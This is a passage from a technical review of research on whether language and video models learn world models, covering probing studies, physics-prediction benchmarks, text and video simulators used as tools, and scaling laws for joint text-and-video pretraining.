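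They also found single neurons that track dates. Setting one of these neurons to different values changed the decade in which the model said a famous song, film and book came out. This shows that the model can use the date information, though the test covered far fewer cases than the Othello interventions.

A map of places describes a part of the state s that no action changes. Gurnee and Tegmark call such representations only an ingredient of a "dynamic causal world model".

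### Good directions from an incoherent map

A probe can find a fact in the activations even if the network's overall model of its world is inconsistent. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, showed this with taxi rides in Manhattan. They generated routes between intersections, wrote each one as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, and trained transformers to predict the next direction. The true world model is a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

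The networks passed the usual tests of whether they had learned the map. Nearly all of the next directions they predicted were legal turns. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of points 97% of the time, and a linear probe could read the current intersection from its activations in 91% of cases.

Vafa and colleagues then tested for consistency. If two routes reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, the network should allow the same continuations after both. They call this compression, and a perfect map scores 1. They also introduced detours by replacing some of the network's directions with random legal ones.

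| Training routes | Probe reads current intersection | Compression score | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Near-shortest paths | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The shortest-path training routes average about 40 tokens, so replacing 1% of turns puts a detour in roughly a third of routes. About a third of the routes failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route fail.

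A network can predict legal moves accurately and still have an incoherent map, because many different states allow the same next move. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 that has seven columns, each 1,000 discs tall, where the only illegal move is to add to a full column. A program that picks columns at random, without using the state of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Two different boards may allow the same moves for hundreds of turns. Similarly, if a network treats two intersections as the same and a driver can go north or east at both, its next direction will still be legal, and the mistake will appear only several turns later. The probe doesn't detect this either, because it shows only that the activations encode the current intersection, and the network's later directions may still depend on the route taken to reach it.

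The taxi result comes from small transformers trained only on directions, though 蒋's article on world models, like much of the public discussion, cites it as evidence about large language models in general. The damage from detours also depended on the training data. The network trained on random walks handled detours almost perfectly until at least half of its turns were random. The network trained on near-shortest paths was fragile despite being just as large, so size does not explain the difference. Random walks contain many more examples of recovering from a wrong turn than efficient routes do. Othello showed the same pattern, with a network trained on random games handling forced moves well and one trained on championship games failing at once. Even so, the map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the random-walk network's routes was wrong, with streets running in impossible directions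 and flyovers above other streets.

They also tested eight large language models on puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues could be true. Its compression score, which measures this consistency, was 0.21, and the best score among the eight models was 0.53. The result shows that a model can solve the puzzles and still score low on compression, but these models are several generations old, so it is only weak evidence about current ones.

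### Orbits with and without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked the same question about physics. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting a sun and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999.

Kepler could also predict orbits, by describing them as ellipses, but Newton later derived those ellipses from a force that weakens with the square of the distance. A network that had learned Newton's law should need few examples to learn a task based on it. Vafa and colleagues therefore fine-tuned theirs to predict the gravitational force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. The predictions were poor. After fine-tuning the network further on thousands of other systems, they searched for the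 formula that best fitted its predictions. Each of five samples gave a different formula, and all were nonsensical. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not involve distance. The task was possible, because a simple method recovered Newton's law every time when given the true positions, velocities and masses.

The same study helps explain the Othello results. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned Othello networks to output the whole board, the boards often had errors but still implied the correct set of legal moves. The networks had recovered "enough of" the board for the task they were trained on. These errors are compatible with the earlier probe results, because a probe that reads each square with 98.3% accuracy gets all 64 squares right only a third of the time if its errors are independent.

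Outsiders can't usually read the activations of proprietary models or fine-tune them freely, so Vafa and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with prompts. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the missing values. The prompt did not say that the numbers were forces. The masses are constant within one system, so the models could have found the missing values by scaling an inverse-square curve to the ten known ones, but most of their answers were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have since replaced all three. It also measured only behaviour under one prompt, and that can't show what the networks represent internally.

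Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the orbit failure to design choices. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so it began training with no information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Even after 20 billion tokens of training, a linear probe of the token representations recovered positions with an R² of only 0.86. Gravity depends on distance, which a network can't calculate without a good representation of position.

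Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens with continuous coordinates. At first, small errors accumulated until the planet flew off or fell into the sun, but adding random noise to the training inputs largely fixed this. With both changes tuned, continuous prediction beat token prediction at every amount of data they tried. This partly supports LeCun's argument that tokens are an awkward way to represent a continuous world, although using fewer, larger bins also gave the network a better map.

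What the network learned then depended on how many past positions it received. With 100, its activations encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (0.9). With only two, they encoded the force with an R² of 0.999. The two-position network would therefore score higher on a probe for Newton's law, but the 100-position network made more accurate long-range predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

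Knowing the force would probably be more useful than fitting an ellipse for a system that has to act. If a spacecraft fires its engine, it moves onto a new orbit, and an ellipse fitted to its old positions no longer predicts its path. Liu and colleagues similarly speculate that only a force-based model would generalise far outside the training data. The orbit data contain no actions, so neither study tests this.

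### Language models as text simulators

A more direct test is to give a language model a situation and an action and have it write what happens next. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) calls a model used this way a text world model.

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in a simulated household, a science laboratory, a text adventure game, a shopping website and a set of software tools. They prompted large models with three examples and fine-tuned small ones on tens of thousands of recorded interactions. In the accuracy figures below, a prediction is correct only if it matches the real next state exactly.

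| Environment | GPT-5, prompted | Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | Rollout consistency of the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 67% | 77% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| Science laboratory | 49% | 73% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| Text adventure | 44% | 49% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| Shopping website | 66% | 57% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| Software tools | 0% | 0% | 48.9% | not tested |

Part of the gap between prompting and fine-tuning probably comes from wording. An exact match requires the model to reproduce the environment's phrasing, and GPT-5's household score rose from 35% to 67% when it was given three examples. The fine-tuned models also received a full description of the household and the laboratory at the start, which would include the contents of closed drawers. Still, a model with only 7 billion parameters learned to predict these two environments almost perfectly.

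The last column measures rollouts. An agent completes a task inside the simulator, and the researchers replay its actions in the real environment. The score is the success rate of the replayed actions divided by the agent's success rate when it works in the real environment directly. A score near 1 means plans made in the simulator still work outside it, even if the simulator got many details wrong. Scores were lowest for the shopping website because the simulator had to invent search results. With GPT-4o as the agent, starting from real search results raised the score from 0.56 to nearly 1.

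Varied training data helped here, as it had with the taxi routes. In the laboratory, a simulator trained only on GPT-4o's behaviour scored 0.49 when a weaker agent, GPT-4o-mini, used it. Training on the same amount of data from four different agents raised this to 0.81. Weak agents take actions that a strong agent never tries, so a simulator's training data needs to include the results of those actions.

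*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, extends the method to seven kinds of software environment, including command lines, websites and Android phones. The team trained language models on more than 10 million recorded interactions, representing screens as structured text instead of pixels. In its benchmark, a judge grades each prediction against the real output on five dimensions, which avoids penalising harmless differences in wording. The trained model beat existing frontier models on this benchmark. Training to predict environments also made the models better agents on seven other benchmarks. Merging world models with language models would require this kind of mutual benefit, but here the models both predicted and acted in text.

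A language model simulating a computer can produce the correct output while tracking the wrong state. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which changes the computer but may print nothing. A simulator that also prints nothing is scored as correct on that step, even if it has not recorded the deletion and later lists the file as present. The same problem arises in Connect 4, and it makes single-step accuracy a poor guide to accuracy over long rollouts. *MemWM* (2026) proposes scoring whether a predicted state preserves the facts that matter for later actions, and adds a memory that stores these facts and retrieves them when the model makes a prediction.

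None of these simulators has to handle continuous physics. The household environment records that a mug is in a cupboard or that a drawer is open, and fixed rules determine what each command does. A text simulator may correctly predict that a glass pushed off a table will fall and break. But whether a two-centimetre push will make it fall depends on the glass's exact position, its shape and the friction under it, which a written description usually leaves out.

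## Tests of physical prediction, with each model alone and with both together

A photograph of a glass near the edge of a table contains some of the physical detail that text simulators lack. Researchers can show the photograph to a multimodal language model and ask what will happen if someone pushes the glass, or give it to a video model as the first frame and see what the model generates. Some researchers have also connected the two models, so that the language model can request a video before it answers.

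### Multimodal language models on physical questions

In *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?*, Gao, Pi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 multimodal language models on WM-ABench, a benchmark of more than 100,000 questions made with six simulators. Some questions concern perception, such as which path an object took across several frames. Others ask for a prediction, such as which image shows the scene after a robot arm pushes a block. Gao and colleagues created tempting wrong answers by rerunning the simulator with a different action or from a different starting state. A model therefore has to predict what the given action does to the given state, which is p(s′ | s, a) in multiple-choice form.

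Almost all the models scored close to chance when distinguishing motion trajectories, which tests perception because the frames already showed the motion. The models also predicted poorly. On navigation over several steps, the best model scored 43.8% and people scored 90%. Qwen2-VL correctly predicted the result of dropping an object 95.3% of the time in one simulator and 59.2% in another, so its success may have depended on how the scene looked. Misperception explains little of the failure to predict. When Gao and colleagues kept only the scenes a model had perceived correctly, its accuracy at predicting collisions, slides and drops changed by at most about four percentage points.

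They also gave newer models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 100 questions per task. Accuracy on simulated driving rose from 60% to 81–85%, while people scored 98%. Accuracy on collisions and slides rose from 47–60% to 60–79%. Judging positions from several camera views remained difficult, and no model scored above 70%.

A model can often guess a physical outcome from what usually happens in similar scenes. Minimal pairs make this harder by using two nearly identical scenes with different correct answers. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) reports that on one such video benchmark, the best model scored 40.2% and people scored 92.9%, while guessing would give 25%. *Can VLMs Predict Future States?* (2025) found that nine models favoured real sequences of observations and actions over altered ones only about half the time.

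These models are now old, but *DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) found the same weakness in much newer ones. Each picture shows a ball about to set off a chain of ramps, pendulums, seesaws and dominoes, and the model has to predict which people in the scene will die. The pictures come in pairs that differ by one to three grid steps in a single quantity, such as the width of a seesaw's counterweight. That difference changes whether one person, labelled the deciding person in the table, lives or dies. The scores come from 124 pictures.

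| Model | Right about the deciding person | Every fate right in both pictures | Deciding person, given the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 72% | 34% | 82% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71% | 34% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 70% | 34% | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69% | 24% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 13% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 59% | 10% | 88% |

A model that gives the same answer for both pictures scores 50% in the first column. Claude Opus 5.5 does only slightly better than that, and no better than the much older Opus 4.1. Ferrara gave the models progressively stronger hints to find out what they lacked. A hint that identified the deciding step raised Opus 5.5 from 59% to 65%. Replacing the picture with exact coordinates changed the unaided scores of three Claude models by at most six points, so misreading the picture was not the main problem. Accuracy rose sharply only when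 Ferrara wrote out the deciding calculation and supplied the numbers for it.

Those numbers included speeds that a still image can't show, so the last hint supplied missing information as well as the right formula. Ferrara also switched off the models' tools, so they couldn't write code to calculate the speeds. The test has no human baseline, but it does show that the models were often confident when they were wrong. Four Claude models made confident predictions about the deciding person in 63–76% of pictures, and only 59–63% of those predictions were right.

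### Video models and physical law

A video model can show the answer to a question but cannot state it in words. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Google's video generator Veo 3 a starting image and a written instruction for each task, without training it on any of them. They studied 18,384 videos across 62 tasks they judged by eye and seven they measured. In a maze task, the video had to show a red circle sliding to a green one without crossing a wall. Within ten attempts, Veo 3 solved 78% of mazes on a 5×5 grid, compared with 14% for Veo 2.

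Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Veo 3 on small mazes written as text characters, but did worse on 9×9 mazes and generally struggled when given a maze as an image. Which kind of model does better can therefore depend on the puzzle's size and format.

Allowing ten attempts makes the test easier. If every maze were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model that succeeded on 14% of single attempts would solve 78% of mazes within ten. Someone also has to pick out the successful video, and a robot about to push a real glass has no known correct answer to check its videos against.

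It is also unclear how much of the reasoning took place in the video model. Google's interface sends each prompt through a language model that rewrites it, and Wiedemer and colleagues think this language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They checked that Gemini 2.5 Pro alone could not reliably solve the mazes from the images, which makes the maze result stronger evidence of reasoning in the video model. Still, the system they tested loosely combined a language model with a video model.

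Wiedemer and colleagues offer weaker evidence on physics. Veo 3 produced plausible videos of floating, burning and falling objects, but they judged only 12 videos per task and did not measure physical accuracy. The Physics-IQ benchmark does measure it, by giving a model the start of a real scene and scoring how closely the generated motion matches what happened. It covers 396 scenes involving solids, fluids, light, heat and magnets, according to *Cosmos 3* (2026), Nvidia's report on its world models.

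The first Physics-IQ results, for Sora and other early video generators, showed that visual realism was largely independent of physical accuracy. *Physics-IQ Verified* (2026) restates this finding and identifies ambiguous prompts and scoring errors in the benchmark. These faults matter more now that developers use the scores as a target. Comparing a generated video with a single recording is also a harsh test when several outcomes are possible, since a video of a breaking glass can obey every physical law and still show the shards landing in different places than in the recording.

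*Principia* (2026) avoids that problem by testing relations that physical laws require. For example, two heavy balls dropped from the same height should land together, even if one weighs twice as much. The study generated more than 4,000 videos and found that current video generators produce attractive textures and motion but do not enforce these relations. Most language models performed near chance at spotting the violations, and the best distinguished correct from incorrect videos 67% of the time. A language model that consults a video model is therefore poor at checking the output it receives.

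*The Flip Test* (2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. It uses pairs of starting frames on either side of a physical threshold. Video models failed to distinguish frames that a multimodal language model could easily tell apart. The language model was right about both frames in 87.3% of 150 real pairs, where guessing would give 25%. Every video model improved when the prompt stated the correct outcome, so part of the failure was in predicting the outcome rather than drawing it.

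*The Flip Test* also gave language-model agents the tools that Ferrara had switched off. An agent that measured the scene with code predicted 96.0% of real frames correctly. Running a physical simulation afterwards changed its final answer in less than 1% of runs. This is good evidence that a language model with code can replace a world model on one type of task, because it outperformed the video models on a job that seems to require one. DominoBench's chains of three to five mechanisms require more calculations in a row, which probably explains some of the difference between the two tests.

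### A language model that consults a video model

Composition could in principle combine the language model's grasp of the question with the video model's detailed picture of the future. Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Meet Language Models*, tested this by connecting Qwen3.5-9B, a multimodal language model with 9 billion parameters, to a video generator called Helios. The language model receives one image, a question about what happens next and four possible answers. It then works through a loop:

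1. It decides whether the question needs a simulation. If not, it answers from the image alone.
2. If it does, the model writes a prompt describing the objects, contacts or motion to show, and Helios generates a rollout.
3. The model checks the rollout and marks it as accepted, rejected or uncertain. Unless it accepts the rollout, it can write a new prompt, up to a limit of three simulations.
4. It states how far to rely on the rollout, and may overrule it.
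5. It chooses an answer.

Zhou and colleagues first tried an untrained version of this arrangement with Gemini 3 Flash and found two failures. When simulation was optional, Gemini often didn't use it, even though the prompt encouraged it for complex spatial problems, a failure they call "simulation inertia". When they required simulation for every question, accuracy did not reliably improve and could fall, because Gemini based answers on simulated videos that looked plausible but showed the wrong outcome. They call this the "forced-simulation paradox".

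Their remedy was to train each decision in the loop. The 9B model first imitated worked examples from a larger system that had seen the real video and the answer. It then made its own attempts while a second model, which could also see the real outcome, scored the alternatives at each decision:

score = 1 if the answer is right − 0.05 per simulation − 0.5 for accepting a bad rollout − 0.25 for rejecting a good one

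A correct answer scores 0.95 after one useful simulation but 0.45 after the model accepts a misleading one. The lower score teaches the model not to trust a bad video, even when its answer happens to be correct. During testing, the 9B model had no access to the real outcomes.

The main test, OpenWorldQA, has 500 questions about real videos. Each question is based on a single frame from before the outcome, and the set covers 12 kinds of physical event, including spills, slides, collapses and collisions. The other test, VRQABench, has 636 questions about mazes and Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes to marked squares.

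| System | OpenWorldQA | VRQABench | Questions simulated, both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 53.4% | 43.2% | none |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 48.2% | 45.9% | none |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted to use Helios | 49.6% | 47.2% | not reported |
| Untrained 9B model alone | 39.8% | 33.2% | none |
| Untrained 9B model, prompted to use Helios | 38.6% | 32.5% | not reported |
| 9B model, imitation training only | 59.6% | 61.8% | 23.0% |
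| 9B model, imitation and standard reinforcement learning | 61.2% | 63.5% | not reported |
| 9B model, full training | 70.4% | 72.3% | 42.5% |
| Full training, forced to simulate every time | 67.2% | 68.6% | 100% |
| Full method without the rollout check | 64.8% | 65.3% | 42.5% |

Access to the video model alone made almost no difference. With it, Gemini answered seven more of the 500 OpenWorldQA questions correctly, and the untrained 9B model did slightly worse. After full training, the 9B model scored far above both larger models, but it had been trained on 3,904 questions made by the same process and they had not. It also did better when it could choose when to simulate than when it had to simulate every time. The difference was only 16 questions on OpenWorldQA, but the same pattern appeared on VRQABench.

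The table cannot show how much of the improvement came from the rollouts. Every trained version with a reported rate used some simulation, and even the version trained only by imitation simulated on 23% of questions. Zhou and colleagues do not give a rate for the version trained with standard reinforcement learning. The comparison lacks a control model that gets the same questions and equally good training but no generated videos.

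Other figures suggest that training accounted for much of the improvement even without Helios. On OpenWorldQA alone, the fully trained model ran simulations for 38.4% of questions and answered 76.6% of those correctly. It answered the rest from the image and got 66.6% right. Some of the questions it didn't simulate may have been easier, since the model chose which ones to simulate. But even if it had guessed at random on every question it simulated, it would have scored about 51% overall, well above the untrained model's 39.8%.

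Zhou and colleagues' benchmark design may also have given training an advantage. They wrote tempting wrong answers and discarded any question that a small GPT model answered correctly twice. The untrained 9B model then got all 42 questions about spatial relations and all 42 about tool use wrong. Random guessing would miss all 42 in either category only about six times in a million, so something in those questions consistently misled the model. Training may have taught it to avoid that type of wrong answer as well as to predict physics.

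The rollouts probably helped. Replacing Helios with a stronger video generator, Wan 2.2, raised accuracy slightly with the same language model. The trained model also accepted 92.3% of good rollouts, but only 15.7% of those that missed the key interaction and 9.0% of corrupted ones. On a set of questions where its own reasoning was wrong but the rollout was right, it answered 85.3% correctly. These results support composition with a trained controller, but they don't establish how large the benefit is.

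### Poor use of an accurate simulator

Combining the two kinds of model can fail even when the predictions are accurate. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on four interactive tasks, including Sokoban and robot manipulation, in which the agent could try an action in an exact copy of the environment before taking it. With this option, the average success rate fell for six models, stayed the same for one, and rose by one or two points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini.

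Using the simulator more often did not reliably improve results. Llama 4 Maverick used it in 99.6% of tasks, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 used it in 21% of tasks, and its success rate rose from 47% to 48%. When Qian and colleagues required every model to simulate before acting, the average across models fell on all four tasks. Agents often repeated the same actions or kept replanning without making progress. More simulator calls were also associated with worse results, although difficult tasks may have prompted more calls.

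For questions about images, Qian and colleagues replaced the exact copy with a video generator, Wan 2.1. GPT-5 never used it, and most scores barely changed. Models that did use it tended to generate a video of the outcome they had already predicted, and a convincing video could reinforce a wrong prediction. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several possible outcomes and comparing them with the evidence, which resembles how a planner uses a world model.

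These models are several generations old and had no training in using a simulator. *PhysMent* (2026) tested newer ones that could query a physics simulator repeatedly. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 29.5% to 66.7% as the limit on iterations increased to 20, but GPT-5.5 peaked at 51.4% with a limit of five. Better models can evidently use accurate simulations, though not consistently. Neither study used a learned world model for these tasks, so both tested only the language model's half of the system.

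A learned world model may be more useful for training another model than for supplying predictions at run time. In *WorldMAP* (2026), o3 became worse at predicting a path through a scene when it also received imagined views from a world model. A separate model, trained on information produced with a world model, made the best predictions in the comparison. Such a system does not have to decide when to trust a rollout while it is running, because the world model is used only during training.

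### Reasoning with generated pictures in one network

A merged network could generate a picture as one step in its reasoning. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models*, tested this with BAGEL, a model that produces both text and images. They trained it to solve the same tasks in three formats: reasoning in words without writing down the state of the scene, describing each state with coordinates or symbols, and generating pictures of the changing scene between written steps. The underlying model and the tasks stay the same across formats, which allows a comparison that Zhou and colleagues lack.

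Generating pictures helped BAGEL substantially when it had to unfold a sheet of paper, follow a bouncing ball, track changes to a group of objects or work out an unseen view of stacked cubes. On the paper task, BAGEL needed less than a quarter as many training examples with pictures to match its accuracy with written states. On the cubes, its written descriptions of the unseen view were almost always wrong, while more than half of the views it generated as pictures had the correct shape. Pictures gave no clear advantage on mazes or Sokoban.

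Wu and colleagues explain the difference with a bound on the error of the final answer:

answer error ≤ reasoning errors + world-modelling errors

Generating a picture can make the next reasoning step easier, which reduces the first term, but any mistake in the picture adds to the second. The picture is worth that risk for a half-folded sheet, whose shape is hard to describe in words. The state of a maze is only a pair of coordinates. A probe found that BAGEL's activations already contained those coordinates before it was trained on mazes. After BAGEL was trained on maze solutions with the coordinates hidden, the probe could read them almost perfectly.

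Training on images could have weakened BAGEL's verbal reasoning, making pictures look more useful than they are. To check, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL on the written formats. It is built on the same language model as BAGEL but cannot generate images. It did about as well as BAGEL did with words and worse than BAGEL did with pictures. Reinforcement learning improved results in every format but did not close the gap.

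This result is better evidence for merger than a shared architecture is, because one network's visual predictions improved its own answers. But it covers only a few puzzle-like tasks, with special training for them, and does not show that BAGEL matches a dedicated language model at writing or a dedicated world model at predicting the effects of actions. It also raises another doubt about VRQABench, because Zhou and colleagues' model requested a video for 55.8% of Sokoban questions, while Wu and colleagues found that generated pictures add little in Sokoban.

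### What four-choice questions miss about control

A four-choice question supplies the possible outcomes, so someone answering one about a nudged glass can rule out three options without knowing exactly where the glass will stop. A robot has to choose the direction and strength of the push, which means comparing the effects of many slightly different actions. OpenWorldQA's questions are mostly about events already under way, so they test little of this. WM-ABench comes closer because its wrong answers show the results of other actions, but it still supplies the outcomes to choose from.

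The questions also have no time limit, so they don't test whether a model can predict fast enough for control. A rollout showing that a glass will fall is useless if it finishes after the glass has fallen. Zhou and colleagues used Wan 2.2 only as a check because it was much slower than Helios.

In another respect the questions are harder than controlling a robot, because the model must answer from a single frame, whereas a robot can push the glass a little, look again and adjust. A policy with only a rough estimate of the friction may succeed this way, so a low score on DominoBench doesn't mean that a robot using the same model will fail.

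A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a world model will be reliable for planning, because the benchmark measures average accuracy on situations its designers selected. A planner that searches for the best predicted result can exploit the model's errors, as Ha and Schmidhuber's *Doom* controller did. A world model could correctly answer 95% of questions about what happens when a glass is pushed, and a planner using it could still choose pushes from the 5% it gets wrong.

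## Training one network on text and video from the start

Generated pictures improved BAGEL's answers, but BAGEL is not a clean test of merger because its developers built it from a language model already trained on text. Many networks that handle both text and images start this way. When one of them does well on a visual task, it is hard to tell how much it learned from images and how much from its earlier training on text. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) removed this confound by training a network from random weights on text, images and video together. They could then leave out one kind of data at a time and see what changed.

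### One transformer with two training objectives

The default network is a transformer with 2.3 billion parameters. Text and images share its attention layers, which pass information between tokens, but have separate feed-forward layers, which process each token on its own. Each token therefore uses only 1.5 billion of the parameters.

For text, the network learns to predict the next token. For images, it learns flow matching, which turns noise into an image step by step. An encoder first converts each image or video frame into 256 latents. Call these z₀, and let ε be random noise. Training blends the two in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

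z_t = (1 − t)ε + t z₀

The network receives this blend, along with any earlier text and frames, and predicts the direction from the noise to the image, z₀ − ε. To generate a frame, it starts from pure noise and follows its own predictions for 25 steps. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two objectives:

loss = text loss + 3 × image loss

In a video, the earlier frames belong to the same clip, so generating a frame means predicting what happens next.

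The network was trained from scratch except for its encoder. The default encoder, SigLIP 2, had already been trained on images paired with text, so it could have brought some knowledge of language into the network. Tong and colleagues avoided this problem in another version by training on raw pixels. That version predicted text slightly better than the versions with encoders, but generated worse images than the one with SigLIP 2.

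### The effect of video on text and of text on images

The main comparison started with a network trained on 520 billion tokens of text. Three others received the same amount of text and about 520 billion tokens of something else: raw video, pictures with captions, or a mixture of video, captioned pictures and recordings with actions. Tong and colleagues compared how well the networks predicted new text, using perplexity:

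perplexity = exp(average of −log p per token)

A perplexity of 13 means the network is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. On new text from the same web collection, the network trained with video did slightly better than the text-only network, and the one trained with captioned pictures did worst. Tong and colleagues attribute this to the captions rather than the pictures, because captions differ from ordinary web text and so shift what the network learns about language. On a less familiar collection of notes, all three networks trained on mixed data did somewhat worse than the text-only network.

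Adding video therefore barely changed text prediction. However, this comparison doubled the total number of tokens while keeping the amount of text constant, and a developer could have used the extra computing power to train on more text. In separate runs at a budget of 10²¹ arithmetic operations, a network trained on text and video still reached a perplexity of 13.3, compared with 13.6 for one trained only on text.

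Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, trained networks that take in images but output only text. They estimated that such a network needs 4.7% more computing power to predict text as well as a text-only one when image-and-text data amounts to 10% of the text data, and 16.9% more when it amounts to 30%.

The benefit in the other direction, from text to images, was clearer. Tong and colleagues trained networks on combinations of 0 to 100 billion text tokens and 0 to 100 billion image tokens, and found that adding text to a fixed amount of image data consistently improved image generation. Better understanding of prompts can explain only part of this improvement, because a later study from Meta and the University of Oxford, *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), found that text also reduced the error on images generated without any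 prompt.

### Navigation from a small share of navigation data

Predicting the next frame of a video involves no action, so it does not meet the functional definition of a world model. Tong and colleagues therefore added recordings from mobile robots. The network receives four frames and a movement, such as half a metre forward with a slight turn, and generates the view that follows. They wrote the movements as ordinary text tokens and did not change the architecture.

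To test the network, they gave it a picture of a goal and had it plan a route. A search procedure proposed 120 sequences of movements, and for each one the network generated eight frames covering the next two seconds. The procedure kept the five sequences whose last frame looked most like the goal and averaged their movements. The score measured how far this plan differed from the path in the recording. LeCun proposed this kind of planning in 2022, and here it was done with a network that can also write text.

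When Tong and colleagues added 50 billion tokens of navigation data to an initial 50 billion, the plans improved moderately. Adding 50 billion tokens of ordinary video instead improved them most, and captioned pictures and even plain text also helped. The researchers then fixed the total at 200 billion tokens and varied the share of navigation data from 0.1% to 25%. Performance levelled off at about 1%, or two billion tokens.

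This is some of the best evidence for merger so far, because general training on text and video made one network better at predicting the effects of actions. It also fits the results from Dreamer 4 and V-JEPA 2. The network also responded to instructions outside its set of movements, such as "get out of the shadow!", but Tong and colleagues give only unscored examples of this.

Three details of the experiment make the 1% figure less striking. The other 99% of the data included videos with machine-written descriptions of the actions in them, so the network was also trained to link actions to their results outside the navigation recordings. The test used one of the robot datasets that supplied training data, so it did not measure out-of-distribution performance. The baseline was the same network trained only on navigation, which may not be as good as the best dedicated world model.

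Navigation is also easy to predict in one respect, because the view from a moving camera changes according to the geometry of the scene, and nothing has to collide, bend or break. The general video would have taught the network little about such events, because Tong and colleagues sampled it at one frame per second. A glass takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table, so most clips would show it standing in one frame and in pieces in the next.

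### Data requirements at larger sizes

A merged network also has to remain practical as it grows. The compute C needed to train a network with N parameters on D tokens is roughly 6ND, so on a fixed compute budget, a bigger network has to train on less data. Tong and colleagues trained networks of several sizes at each of several budgets and found the size with the lowest error on text and on images. They then measured how the best size changed as the budget grew.

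For text, the optimal size grew as C^0.47 and the optimal amount of data as C^0.53, so the two should grow almost together. For images, the exponents were 0.37 and 0.63. Dividing each data exponent by the matching size exponent shows how much data a network of a given size should have:

- Text data ∝ N^(0.53/0.47) ≈ N^1.13
- Visual data ∝ N^(0.63/0.37) ≈ N^1.70
- Visual data ÷ text data ∝ N^0.57

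Going from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters multiplies the optimal amount of text by about 180 and the optimal amount of visual data by about 2,500. The optimal ratio of visual data to text therefore grows about 14-fold (100^0.57 ≈ 14). At a trillion parameters, the ratio is about 51 times what it was at 1 billion. A trillion-parameter network would need 51 times as much visual data as text only if the optimal amounts were equal at 1 billion parameters.

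A large combined network therefore has no single amount of training that suits both text and visual data. Its developer must either stop before the network has had enough visual data or keep training it on text beyond the most efficient point. Developers already train many language models on more text than these formulas recommend, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

The 51-fold figure also depends on extending a trend far beyond the networks it was measured on. If the exponent for visual data were 0.60 instead of 0.63, the growth at a trillion parameters would be only 13-fold. Exponents vary this much between studies. Wu and colleagues found that the optimal amount of text grew only as about C^0.35 in their networks. Their networks never generate images, so their results don't test the figure for vision, but the studies disagree widely about text.

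### Mixture of experts

A mixture-of-experts architecture narrows the gap. It replaces each feed-forward layer with many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token through only a few of them. The network can then hold far more parameters without doing more computation per token. Tong and colleagues repeated their measurements with 16 times as many experts as each token uses. In the table, N counts only the parameters that a token uses, and the last two columns apply the arithmetic above to both architectures.

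| Architecture | Text data grows as | Visual data grows as | Growth in vision's relative need, 1B to 100B | Growth, 1B to 1T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | C^0.53 | C^0.63 | about 14-fold | about 51-fold |
| Mixture of experts | C^0.59 | C^0.64 | about 5-fold | about 10-fold |

The difference between the two exponents halves, from 0.10 to 0.05, almost entirely because the text exponent rises towards the visual one. A mixture of experts therefore makes it easier to balance learning from text and video. But it does not reduce the amount of video a large network needs, and it increases the amount of text, which is scarcer.

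Joint training did slightly better than text-only training in the dense networks, but slightly worse in the mixture of experts, which is the better architecture. At 10²¹ operations, the text-only mixture of experts reached a perplexity of 12.0 and the joint one 12.3.

Tong and colleagues then examined how text and images were divided among the experts in one of these networks. The network had 13.5 billion parameters and 256 experts in each expert layer, and each token used 16 of those experts. It was trained on a trillion tokens, half of them text. They called an expert a text expert if text tokens used it more than three times as often as image tokens did, and a vision expert if the reverse was true.

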